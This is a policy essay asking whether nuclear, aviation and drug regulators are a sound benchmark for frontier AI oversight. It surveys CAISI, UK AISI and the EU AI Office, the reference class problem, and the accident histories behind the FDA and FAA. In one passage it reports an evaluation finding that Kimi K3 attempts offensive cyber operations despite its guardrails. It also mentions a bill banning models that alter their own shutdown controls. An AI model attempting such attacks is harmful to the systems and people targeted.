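# Whether mature hazardous-industry regulators are an apt reference class for frontier AI

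## What is being compared, and what is the comparison used for?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's permission to run a nuclear reactor, sell a new type of airliner or market a new medicine. No agency routinely gives or refuses such permission for a frontier model. People who think governments oversee AI too little often start from this contrast, and they usually name the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These are mature regulators, meaning long-established safety agencies with legal powers, settled methods and steady budgets.

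A *reference class* is a set of past or existing cases used to judge a new one. Whether the NRC, FAA and FDA are a good reference class for frontier AI depends on what they do, what governments have set up for AI so far, and what the comparison is used for.

### What the NRC, FAA and FDA do

The NRC licenses the construction and operation of commercial nuclear reactors. It also writes the technical rules, stations inspectors at operating plants, investigates incidents, and can fine an operator or order a reactor to shut down. Congress created it in 1974 as an independent regulator, which, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, shielded it from political and industry influence. Licence fees from the utilities cover more than 80 per cent of its operating budget, according to Fierce Network, a telecoms trade publication.

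The FAA regulates through certificates. A manufacturer has to show, by analysis and by ground and flight tests, that a new aircraft design meets the agency's standards, and airlines, pilots and individual aircraft need certificates of their own. The agency inspects all of them and can ground a fleet or fine an airline. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with no power to make rules, leads crash investigations, so the people looking for the cause of a crash are not the people who approved the aircraft. Most FAA staff work on air traffic control, which the agency also runs, and this affects any comparison of staff numbers.

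A drug company may not test a new compound on people until the FDA has had a chance to object, and may not sell it until the agency has reviewed the trial results and found the drug safe and effective for its intended use. This is called *approval regulation*, in which permission depends on the results of required tests. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA inspects the factories, collects reports of side effects and can press for a recall. It goes to court through the Justice Department for seizures and prosecutions.

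### Who oversees frontier AI now

The main American office for testing frontier AI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement and standards arm of the Commerce Department, and tests American models under voluntary agreements with the developers. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most writing about the office calls it CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit models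 for federal review up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", but submission is still voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives $10 million a year, which matches the money from Congress without the loan. The budget may grow, as the White House has requested $27 million for 2027. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill to write the office into law. Transformer puts the bill's funding at $20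 million, the most House procedure allowed.

CAISI has problems besides money. In April the White House removed its director after four days in the job. The next director left after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

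Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios are consistent if the first includes the loan in CAISI's budget ($15 million) and the second excludes it ($10 million), since both then imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, or about $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), gives no period for the spending. The money would roughly triple the institute's annual budget if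 spent in one year, or raise it by a little under half if spread over four.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it does seem to get more done with what it has. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The two offices also work together. Their preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found that its guardrails do not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A congressional letter to the Commerce Secretary cited this result in August, and *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, summarises the letter.

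The EU AI Office is the only one of these AI bodies with the force of law behind it. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's AI law of 2024. Since August 2026 the Commission, working through the Office, has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still need no approval before release. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, but that number includes people who promote AI in European industry as well as people who enforce the rules. The Office shares a Commission department's budget, so it has no budget figure directly comparable with CAISI's.

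### The benchmark argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from the mature regulators runs like this:

1. Governments give hazardous industries such as nuclear power, aviation and medicines a certain level of oversight.
2. Frontier AI is at least as hazardous as those industries.
3. Frontier AI gets far less oversight than they do.
4. So governments are neglecting the oversight of frontier AI.

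The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the older industries get roughly the right amount of oversight for hazards of their size, an assumption people rarely state. Without it, the gap between the NRC and CAISI could just as well mean that governments give nuclear power too much oversight.

The claim that AI is at least as hazardous as the industries it is compared with is the most disputed, partly because "hazardous" can refer to the damage a technology has done, the damage one should expect from it, or the worst it could do. People who make the benchmark argument mostly have the worst case in mind. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who wants a federal AI agency, speaks of a "civilizational extinction risk". If he is right, a reactor meltdown would be much less severe than AI's worst case. Judged only by deaths to date, though, medicines are far more hazardous than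 AI.

Few people would deny that frontier AI gets less oversight. The NRC's budget in the mid-2020s was a little under $1 billion a year, while CAISI's is $10 million or $15 million. But a testing office's budget is an imperfect measure of how much control a government has. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI was only peripherally involved. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a "war of influence" among officials, advisers and business leaders with the president's ear, and CAISI's briefings and tests seem to have had little effect on it. The American government can therefore stop a model, but it lacks a standing procedure like the NRC's for deciding when to do so.

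### Four uses of the comparison

People may compare frontier AI with nuclear power or aviation to measure a shortfall in oversight, design an agency, forecast what government will do, or persuade an audience. Each purpose requires the cases to be similar in different ways, so a comparison can work for one purpose and fail for another.

To *measure* a shortfall, one compares regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, access and legal power with which a public body can oversee an industry. The hazards must be of similar size and the figures must count the same things, but AI need not fail in the way reactors fail. In practice, the figures often count different things. For example, the NRC's budget is paid mostly by utilities, while CAISI's appropriation is money voted by Congress. Comparing the two totals is fine for judging how much work each body can do, but if the question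 is what taxpayers spend on each hazard, the NRC figure is too large by a factor of five or more.

Using the comparison to *design* an agency requires similarity in how regulation works. The Associated Press story on CAISI draws a contrast with car safety, where federal researchers put crash-test dummies in cars, run the cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. That works because a crash in a laboratory is much like a crash on a road. A designer who wants to copy the arrangement for AI has to know whether any test of a model predicts real-world harm nearly as well, and even an exact match in the size of the hazard wouldn't help answer that.

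The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama, uses the comparison to consider how an AI regulator should be designed. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) begins with the benchmark argument that the United States has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and needs an AI commission now. Sunstein then offers sixteen design notes, which he calls preliminary and tentative, with the NRC and the EPA as alternative models. Congress made the NRC an independent body with several members and a chair, whereas the EPA, which President Nixon set up through a reorganisation plan in 1970, is an executive agency under a single head. Sunstein leans towards the NRC's form, with five members, because a group deliberates more and independence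 reduces political pressure. But the Supreme Court has recently rejected independent agencies, apart from the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. His fallback is for the president to promise publicly not to remove members without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

Sunstein says the commission should be able to investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He takes the commission's structure from nuclear regulation, but says it is "not clear" whether the commission should license anything or draw its funds from the companies it oversees. Licensing is the NRC's main power, and fees supply most of its budget.

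Khanna, by contrast, uses the comparison to persuade. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, a Pennsylvania news site, he listed the federal regulators of electricity, nuclear power and aviation and asked for an AI agency stronger than the Commerce Department's office. In a social media post in September, Khanna (2026) called for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". The comparison is persuasive because readers already know that someone checks reactors and aeroplanes, and most are glad of it, so one clause can replace a long explanation. For this purpose, the comparison only has to be familiar and true in the respect claimed, and readers don't need to know how the FAA certifies aircraft.

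By the end of the month the slogan had become the outline of a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna had shared. A new agency would write safety rules and license both the training and the deployment of models. Independent auditors would sit inside every frontier lab and report to the agency, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. These provisions have fairly close nuclear counterparts in reactor licences, the NRC's resident inspectors, and the liability cover that American law requires of reactor operators. The bill would also ban models that improve themselves, or that alter their own shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and an agency approves. This ban has no nuclear counterpart because reactors do not redesign themselves, so the drafters would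 have to invent methods for enforcing it instead of borrowing the NRC's.

The three agencies are least useful for *forecasting*. An estimate based on how similar cases turned out, rather than on the details of the case itself, is called the *outside view*, and it is only as good as the list of cases. The NRC, FAA and FDA are on the list because somebody succeeded in creating them. A forecast of whether and when Congress will create an AI regulator also needs to include the technologies for which people demanded a regulator and never got one, or it will overstate the chances.

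Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, gave Transformer a forecast that doesn't depend on a list of comparable agencies. He expects long quiet spells broken by short bursts of legislation. Perhaps nothing will happen for a while, then "some scary thing happens", and there is sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. The politics of late 2026 give some support to the idea that a burst is near. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the incoming Democratic majority in Congress appears eager to regulate. A bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence with the power to issue permits is also gaining support, Wilkins reports, though more moderate Democrats may not back it. Facts like these are probably more useful for forecasting 2027 than the founding of the NRC is.

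### The NRC as a warning

Some critics of nuclear regulation use it as a warning for AI. Techdirt's *DOGE Goes Nuclear* notes that people regard the NRC as the international gold standard, but that critics, many of them in Silicon Valley, portray it as an obstacle to innovation. Their best evidence is that no reactor whose developers first applied to the NRC itself, and not to its predecessor, produced power until 2023, when a unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up years late and billions of dollars over budget. In the meantime, coal and gas plants generated electricity that reactors might have supplied, and their smoke killed people. The critics argue that an agency gets blamed for accidents but hardly ever for plants that nobody built, so it tends to delay. They expect an AI regulator with the same incentives to hold back useful medicine and science in the same way.

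The timing counts against the strong form of this story. American utilities eventually cancelled nearly all the reactors they ordered after 1973, and the NRC only began operating in 1975. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, interest rates were rising, and large plants had become poor investments. Regulation also raised costs, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when builders had to change half-finished plants. So the NRC is part of the explanation, but how large a part is contested. France and South Korea built large fleets of reactors under their own licensing systems, which makes it hard to blame licensing itself.

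How much the objection matters also depends on the use. It is a serious warning for anyone designing an agency, and Sunstein's notes contain a partial answer to it. The NRC must secure what the law calls adequate protection of the public without regard to cost, whereas his commission would generally have to consider costs and benefits when it made rules. For measuring a shortfall the objection strikes at the unstated premise that older industries get the right amount of oversight, but it moves the result less than one might expect. Suppose the critics are right and a sensible NRC would be half its present size. The benchmark would still be more than thirty times CAISI's budget. (Size and strictness are different things in any case. An agency can be slow *because* it has too few people to read the applications.)

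The Trump administration has sided with the critics. In 2025 the president issued executive orders that put the NRC's rulemaking under White House review and required the commission to shorten its licensing timelines. That June he fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken up for the agency's independence. The commission has since proposed a faster licensing route for very small reactors. A coalition of state attorneys general opposes the rule as unsafe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Attempt to Expedite Microreactors* (2026). Anyone who now proposes an agency "like the NRC" therefore has to say whether they mean the commission as it was in 2024 or as these changes are remaking it.

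## What makes a reference class apt?

Frontier AI is a hazardous technology, which is why people compare it with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. It is also software, a young industry and a matter of national security. The US government has mostly left ordinary software alone, but it controls nuclear weapons itself. So how much oversight looks normal for AI depends heavily on which description one starts from.

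### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The English logician John Venn gave an early statement of it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using made-up statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Judged as an Englishman, he would probably be harmed by living there, but judged as a tuberculosis patient, he would probably benefit. He can't tell from the two figures alone which one to use.

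Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. To predict how John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, will do in Madeira, we would look up how other English patients with tuberculosis have done there. But every added detail shrinks the class, and a full description of John Smith fits only him, which leaves no past cases to use. The rule can also fail to select a single class, because there may be good records for Englishmen and for tuberculosis patients but none for English tuberculosis patients.

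The problem is best known as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but other definitions don't obviously avoid it. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which records should guide the belief. Another response is that probabilities are always relative to a description, so Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English, another given that he is ill, and no chance independent of any description. That removes the contradiction, but Smith still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to board the ship.

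*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can make the problem much smaller for people who make a great many predictions at once, such as an insurer or a hospital, although they cannot solve it for one individual. How much oversight frontier AI should get is a question about one individual case.

### What the outside view needs

The outside view relies on a reference class. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman stumbled on this approach. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write an Israeli school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the book would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others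 had taken between seven and ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the textbook was never used. Fox had already known about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo generalised the lesson in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past. The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg used this idea to build a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the projects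 to be comparable.

These two demands can conflict even where the data are good. In Flyvbjerg's figures, roads cost on average 20 per cent more than forecast, and bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more. A planner with a road tunnel budgeted at £100 million should therefore expect to pay £120 million if the tunnel counts as a road and £134 million if it counts as a tunnel. Either estimate is probably better than £100 million. People who disagree about the class can still agree that the budget is too low, and something similar could be true of AI oversight.

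The procedure needs many finished cases with reliable records. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding good projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part of the work, and says that choosing the class takes "both art and science". Three agencies chosen because they are well known don't form a distribution. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the record, and that a class is harder to choose when the technology is new and unfamiliar. He doesn't think this matters much for most projects, since even a city's first tram line has precedents elsewhere. Both problems apply to frontier AI, because the technology is new everywhere and the people most worried about it fear an outcome with no precedent.

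Another obstacle is that no record shows how much oversight an industry *should* have had, and more data wouldn't change this. By contrast, we can check a forecast of a tunnel's cost once the tunnel is finished. A survey of past industries can show how much oversight governments usually provide, and a forecaster might use that. But to infer how much AI needs, the forecaster has to argue by analogy that AI resembles those industries in whatever made their oversight necessary.

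### Which differences count

In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a ginger-beer maker was liable to a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. Courts then had to decide which other cases were like this one. They applied the principle when an engineering firm's careless repair made a lift collapse, but not when a defective crane hurt a workman. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the decisions depended on whether the injured person could have examined the thing beforehand. The workman could have, and even knew about the defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes these cases among its examples of analogical arguments.

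In the encyclopedia's terms, an argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the *source*, with the case in question, the *target*. The reasoning is that the two are alike in certain respects and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. In the benchmark argument, the source is an industry such as nuclear power, the target is frontier AI, and the further feature is the need for a large regulator with strong powers.

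Counting similarities and differences, as people often do, doesn't show whether an analogy supports its conclusion, because many of them are irrelevant to that conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this similarity that lines of equal length do too.

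Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed three stricter conditions in 1966. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia finds the last two conditions on the right track but too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin knew that lightning shared twelve properties with laboratory electricity, and he guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. It was a good guess, although he knew of no causal link between the shared properties and the attraction. Hesse's third condition also treats whether a difference is essential as fixed, when in practice it depends on what is being inferred.

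Paul Bartha's 2010 account fixes this by starting from the inference. It requires a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the further feature. It also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, so there must be no *critical disanalogy*, meaning a difference that breaks the connection. All other differences can be ignored, however striking.

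A difference between two cases can even strengthen an argument from one to the other. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now. But because cold is bad for life, the Antarctic microbes support the idea of life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on Mars today. Similarly, showing that AI differs from nuclear power doesn't by itself show that AI needs less oversight.

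The encyclopedia also distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable to some degree from those that only show it deserves serious investigation. The comparison with the NRC can fairly easily show that the claim that AI needs a substantial regulator deserves serious investigation. Many more conditions must hold before the comparison supports a particular budget.

### A test for each difference

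To apply Bartha's account to the benchmark argument, one has to say why a mature regulator needs the capacity it has. Four things seem to do most of the work:

- **Hazard:** how much damage the industry could do, and how likely that is.
- **Workload:** how many sites, products, applications and changes officials have to examine.
- **Legal duty:** what the law requires the agency to do, such as licensing every reactor.
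- **Available knowledge:** whether officials have methods that can tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

A difference between AI and the older industries, then, is relevant to how much capacity AI oversight needs only if it changes at least one of these four. If it does, the next question is whether the change raises or lowers the capacity needed, and roughly by how much. A single difference may raise it in some ways and lower it in others.

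*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that researchers regularly point out that a reactor is a physical plant while a model is software. This difference increases the hazard in one way, since a thief can copy a model and run it elsewhere but can't copy a reactor. It makes some of the regulator's work easier and some harder. Testers can examine a model from their own office and rerun many tests automatically, but a secret training run is probably easier to hide than a secret reactor. The difference doesn't change the legal duty, because a legislature can require permission for software as well as for a physical plant. It also doesn't directly affect what people can know about the system. Nobody can read off a model's behaviour from its inner workings, but that is because of how developers train models, since programmers can read ordinary software line by line.

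Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator of physical plants has 100 staff, 40 of whom inspect sites. A software regulator might need only 20 inspectors, but another 15 staff to deal with theft and hidden training runs. If the other 60 jobs stay the same, it needs 95 staff, so a difference between plants and software that sounds decisive changes the benchmark by only 5 per cent. Other numbers would give a different result, and anyone who thinks the difference is decisive should say which numbers they are assuming.

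The answer also depends on which of the four uses of the comparison is meant. When the comparison is used to design an agency, a particular tool has to carry over, and the same difference matters far more. An inspector who can learn a lot about a reactor by walking round it would learn very little about a model by walking round a data centre, so resident inspectors like the NRC's would have to do quite different work.

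Some alleged differences are doubtful even before the test is applied. Critics of the nuclear comparison say that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that AI does not. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the claim about nuclear technology in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on opposing views of where the line was, and that governments had to negotiate it.

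A weakness of the test is that it assumes hazard, workload, duty and knowledge explain the NRC's size. If the size mostly reflects politics, such as which committee writes the budget or how frightened voters were in a particular decade, then AI could match nuclear power on all four counts and the match would not show how big its regulator should be. Politics surely explains part of the NRC's size, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because staff have to inspect reactors and read applications. The benchmark is therefore better read as a rough order of magnitude than as a target.

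### A search across every federal agency

Nearly everyone who compares AI with older industries picks the agencies by intuition. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to do better. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored every US federal agency for which they could find data, looking for those with extremely high scores on qualities that seemed relevant to an AI regulator. They used five variables:

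- **Intensiveness**, the weight of an agency's requirements. They counted words such as "shall" and "must" in its part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of all federal agencies.
- **Expertise**, the share of an agency's employees with a doctorate.
- **Enforcement against powerful companies.** They took each agency's 1,000 largest fines since 2000, kept those on companies now in the S&P 500 share index, and combined the total value with the number of fines above two thresholds.
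- **Risk assessment**, the number of times that "risk assessment" and related terms occur in an agency's rules.
- **Uncertainty assessment**, a similar count of terms such as "Monte Carlo", "fault tree" and "sensitivity analysis".

The study rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1 and took the average. The EPA came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. The NRC, FDA and FAA all reached the top 5 per cent, so the usual choices are defensible on these measures. Percentile ranks don't show how far apart the agencies are, so the table below gives their combined scores. The scores for the EPA and the Federal Reserve are those the study reports, and the other three come from applying its formula to its published data.

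| Agency | Binding words | Staff with doctorates | Fines over $30m on large companies | Risk terms | Uncertainty terms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 4,823,377 | 12.8% | 52 | 409 | 94 | 1.00 |
| Federal Reserve | 400,042 | 19.2% | 18 | 1,165 | 11 | 0.54 |
| NRC | 597,188 | 8.2% | 1 | 392 | 14 | 0.24 |
| FDA | 945,869 | no data | 18 | 116 | 0 | 0.18 |
| FAA | 922,833 | no data | 4 | 63 | 14 | 0.16 |

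The NRC, a supposed gold standard, is in the 98th percentile overall, with about a quarter of the EPA's score, but only in the 48th percentile on enforcement. Fines are a narrow measure of enforcement, however. Anderson-Samways and colleagues note that the FDA usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them, and the NRC can similarly order a reactor to shut down. When they interviewed five experts on federal regulation to check the scores, three named the Department of Transportation as a strong enforcer, yet it was in the 36th percentile.

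Word counts treat every agency alike and show what the written rules require, but they don't show what officials do in practice, as three of the five interviewees pointed out. The clearest failure is the FDA's score of zero for uncertainty. The agency uses clinical trial statistics to decide whether drugs work, and two interviewees named it as good at dealing with uncertainty. The counts are also totals, so a long rulebook scores higher than a short one that is just as careful. Automated counting also can't identify which rules matter for AI. The highest-scoring individual regulations included one on hemp production and another on when trains must sound their horns.

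The researchers had planned a sixth variable for *tail risks*, which are very unlikely but catastrophic dangers, using search terms such as "black swan" and "catastrophic risk". Before counting, they asked experts whether each term captured the concept it was meant to measure. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.86 for the risk-assessment terms, 0.38 for the uncertainty terms and −0.02 for the tail-risk terms. The researchers discarded the tail-risk counts. The interviews didn't provide a substitute, because two experts thought that no federal agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risks, while others named the EPA, the NRC or the Department of Homeland Security.

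Losing this variable is a problem because the benchmark argument relies heavily on AI's worst case. If those two experts are right, the argument itself is also weaker, because one cannot infer how much capacity a catastrophic tail risk requires from agencies that never built their capacity around such a risk.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues present their results as a list of agencies worth studying and warn against reading them as endorsements or firm rankings. The warning matters especially for anyone measuring how far a new office falls short, because the search selected agencies for their extreme scores and almost any new office would look weak beside them. But extreme cases are the right ones to study when designing an AI agency, and the list adds several candidates, including financial regulators and the FAA's commercial space office, to the usual three.

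### What a loose analogy is good for

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, thinks critics of the nuclear comparison demand too much similarity. Her review covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She accepts that there are large differences, including the speed of AI progress, the dominance of private companies, and the lack of a shared view of the risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. But she finds that many writers use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity.

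Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history. One group has adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country makes a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Others look for warnings. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to cement American dominance and rejected it, and an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead might well be rejected for the same reason. The plan is also useful to people who want to widen the debate, because it shows that governments have seriously discussed handing a powerful technology to an international body.

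Of the four uses, this argument supports *design*, at least the part that involves finding ideas and rejecting bad ones. One work in the review draws on incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation to suggest that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This requires only that developers notice failures and near misses and that others could learn from them, not that models fail as reactors do. But Hatz agrees that direct transfer, such as copying a whole institution, does need close similarity.

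Even the warnings depend on something like Bartha's test. Hatz says that if a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI because the two differ, finding this out is a lesson in itself. That's true only if we know which difference would make the policy fail, not just that the two differ.

Her evidence has limits too. Most of the 43 works concern weapons, treaties and international bodies, and only one of her four categories covers domestic safety regulation, where the NRC and FAA belong. She also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample leans towards researchers who found nuclear history useful. It is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how often it has misled them.

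The other three uses gain less. Persuasion hardly needed help. Forecasting gets none because, as several of the reviewed authors admit, nuclear history happened once and nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened. Measuring a shortfall gets none either, because nobody can do that with a borrowed concept or a cautionary tale.

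## Did the mature regulators grow out of accidents?

The common account that disasters made the NRC, FAA and FDA so large fits medicines fairly well, aviation less well and nuclear power badly. In this account, deaths frightened voters, and Congress responded by creating an agency or giving an existing one more power. If that were the whole story, the agencies' staff numbers would partly reflect past deaths, and nobody should expect frontier AI to have an agency of that size before its first disaster.

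### Medicines

The first general drug law in the United States came out of a campaign by Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Wiley won federal money in 1902 to test food preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers, then took the case for regulation to women's clubs and journalists. The resulting Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made false labels illegal but required no safety tests. Wiley's bureau, the forerunner of the FDA, had to enforce the law with little power. In 1916 the bureau found that Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

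A stricter law for vaccines and antitoxins did follow an accident. In 1901 a contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, and the next year Congress required makers of these products to hold a licence.

Safety rules for ordinary drugs came only after a larger disaster. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold the result as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had broken no drug safety law, because none existed. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The agency sent all 239 of its field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles.

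Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. But a bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. The deaths led Congress to pass the stalled bill and to add the review of new drugs to it.

In 1960, 22 years after that law, the FDA had seven full-time and four part-time doctors reviewing drug applications. One was Frances Kelsey. In her first month she received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. A chemist and a pharmacologist helped her. The three worked in separate departments, one of them in another building, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects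 catastrophe* notes that there were no formal requirements for the data a company had to submit. Much therefore depended on the reviewer. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept objecting, despite dozens of visits from the company. In late 1961 reports arrived from Europe of babies born without arms or legs. Thalidomide severely harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide. Seventeen were American, mostly because the company had already given out tablets through doctors for what it called trials.

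The 1962 amendments to the drug law greatly increased the FDA's powers. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, report side effects, and get informed consent from people in trials. Here, too, the bill already existed and was in trouble before the disaster led Congress to pass it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices. John Swann, an FDA historian, says several factors contributed to the amendments and begins his explanation in 1938.

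Thalidomide is not a simple case of a regulator failing and then receiving more power, because most of the harm happened abroad and the American system had worked. A tiny staff was enough because the law let Kelsey keep a drug off the market. If CAISI found a comparable fault in an AI model, it would still have to rely on the developer or the White House to act. The American system also worked partly by luck, since another of the eleven doctors might have let the application through.

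The FDA's later growth had other causes. AIDS patients and drug companies complained that approvals took too long, which led Congress in 1992 to let the agency charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs. The FDA used the money to hire about 600 more reviewers. Some of its present staff are therefore there to speed up approvals, and a count of staff doesn't separate them from the people whose jobs go back to 1937 or 1962.

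### Aviation

Aviation's first federal safety law had the support of the industry it regulated. According to the FAA's short history, leaders of the young industry pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. Crashes had killed many of the early airmail pilots, but the argument that proved persuasive was that people wouldn't buy tickets if they were afraid to fly. The Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and set up navigation aids.

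The founding of the FAA is more closely connected with accidents. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. In the spring of 1958 two more airliners collided with military jets in separate accidents. A senator introduced a bill for a new agency the day after the second of these, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August. The act created an independent Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which took charge of airspace for both civil and military aircraft.

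Even so, Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan how to modernise the airways in February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon collision. Traffic was growing, the first American jet airliners were about to enter service, and everyone in the industry knew the existing system couldn't cope. The collisions probably had more effect on when Congress acted and how far it went than on whether it acted.

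Midair collisions also mainly expanded one part of the agency, because they were a reason to build radar stations and hire air traffic controllers, whose job has no close equivalent in frontier AI. A benchmark that excludes controllers therefore also excludes much of the growth that the Grand Canyon collision helped cause.

### Learning from crashes

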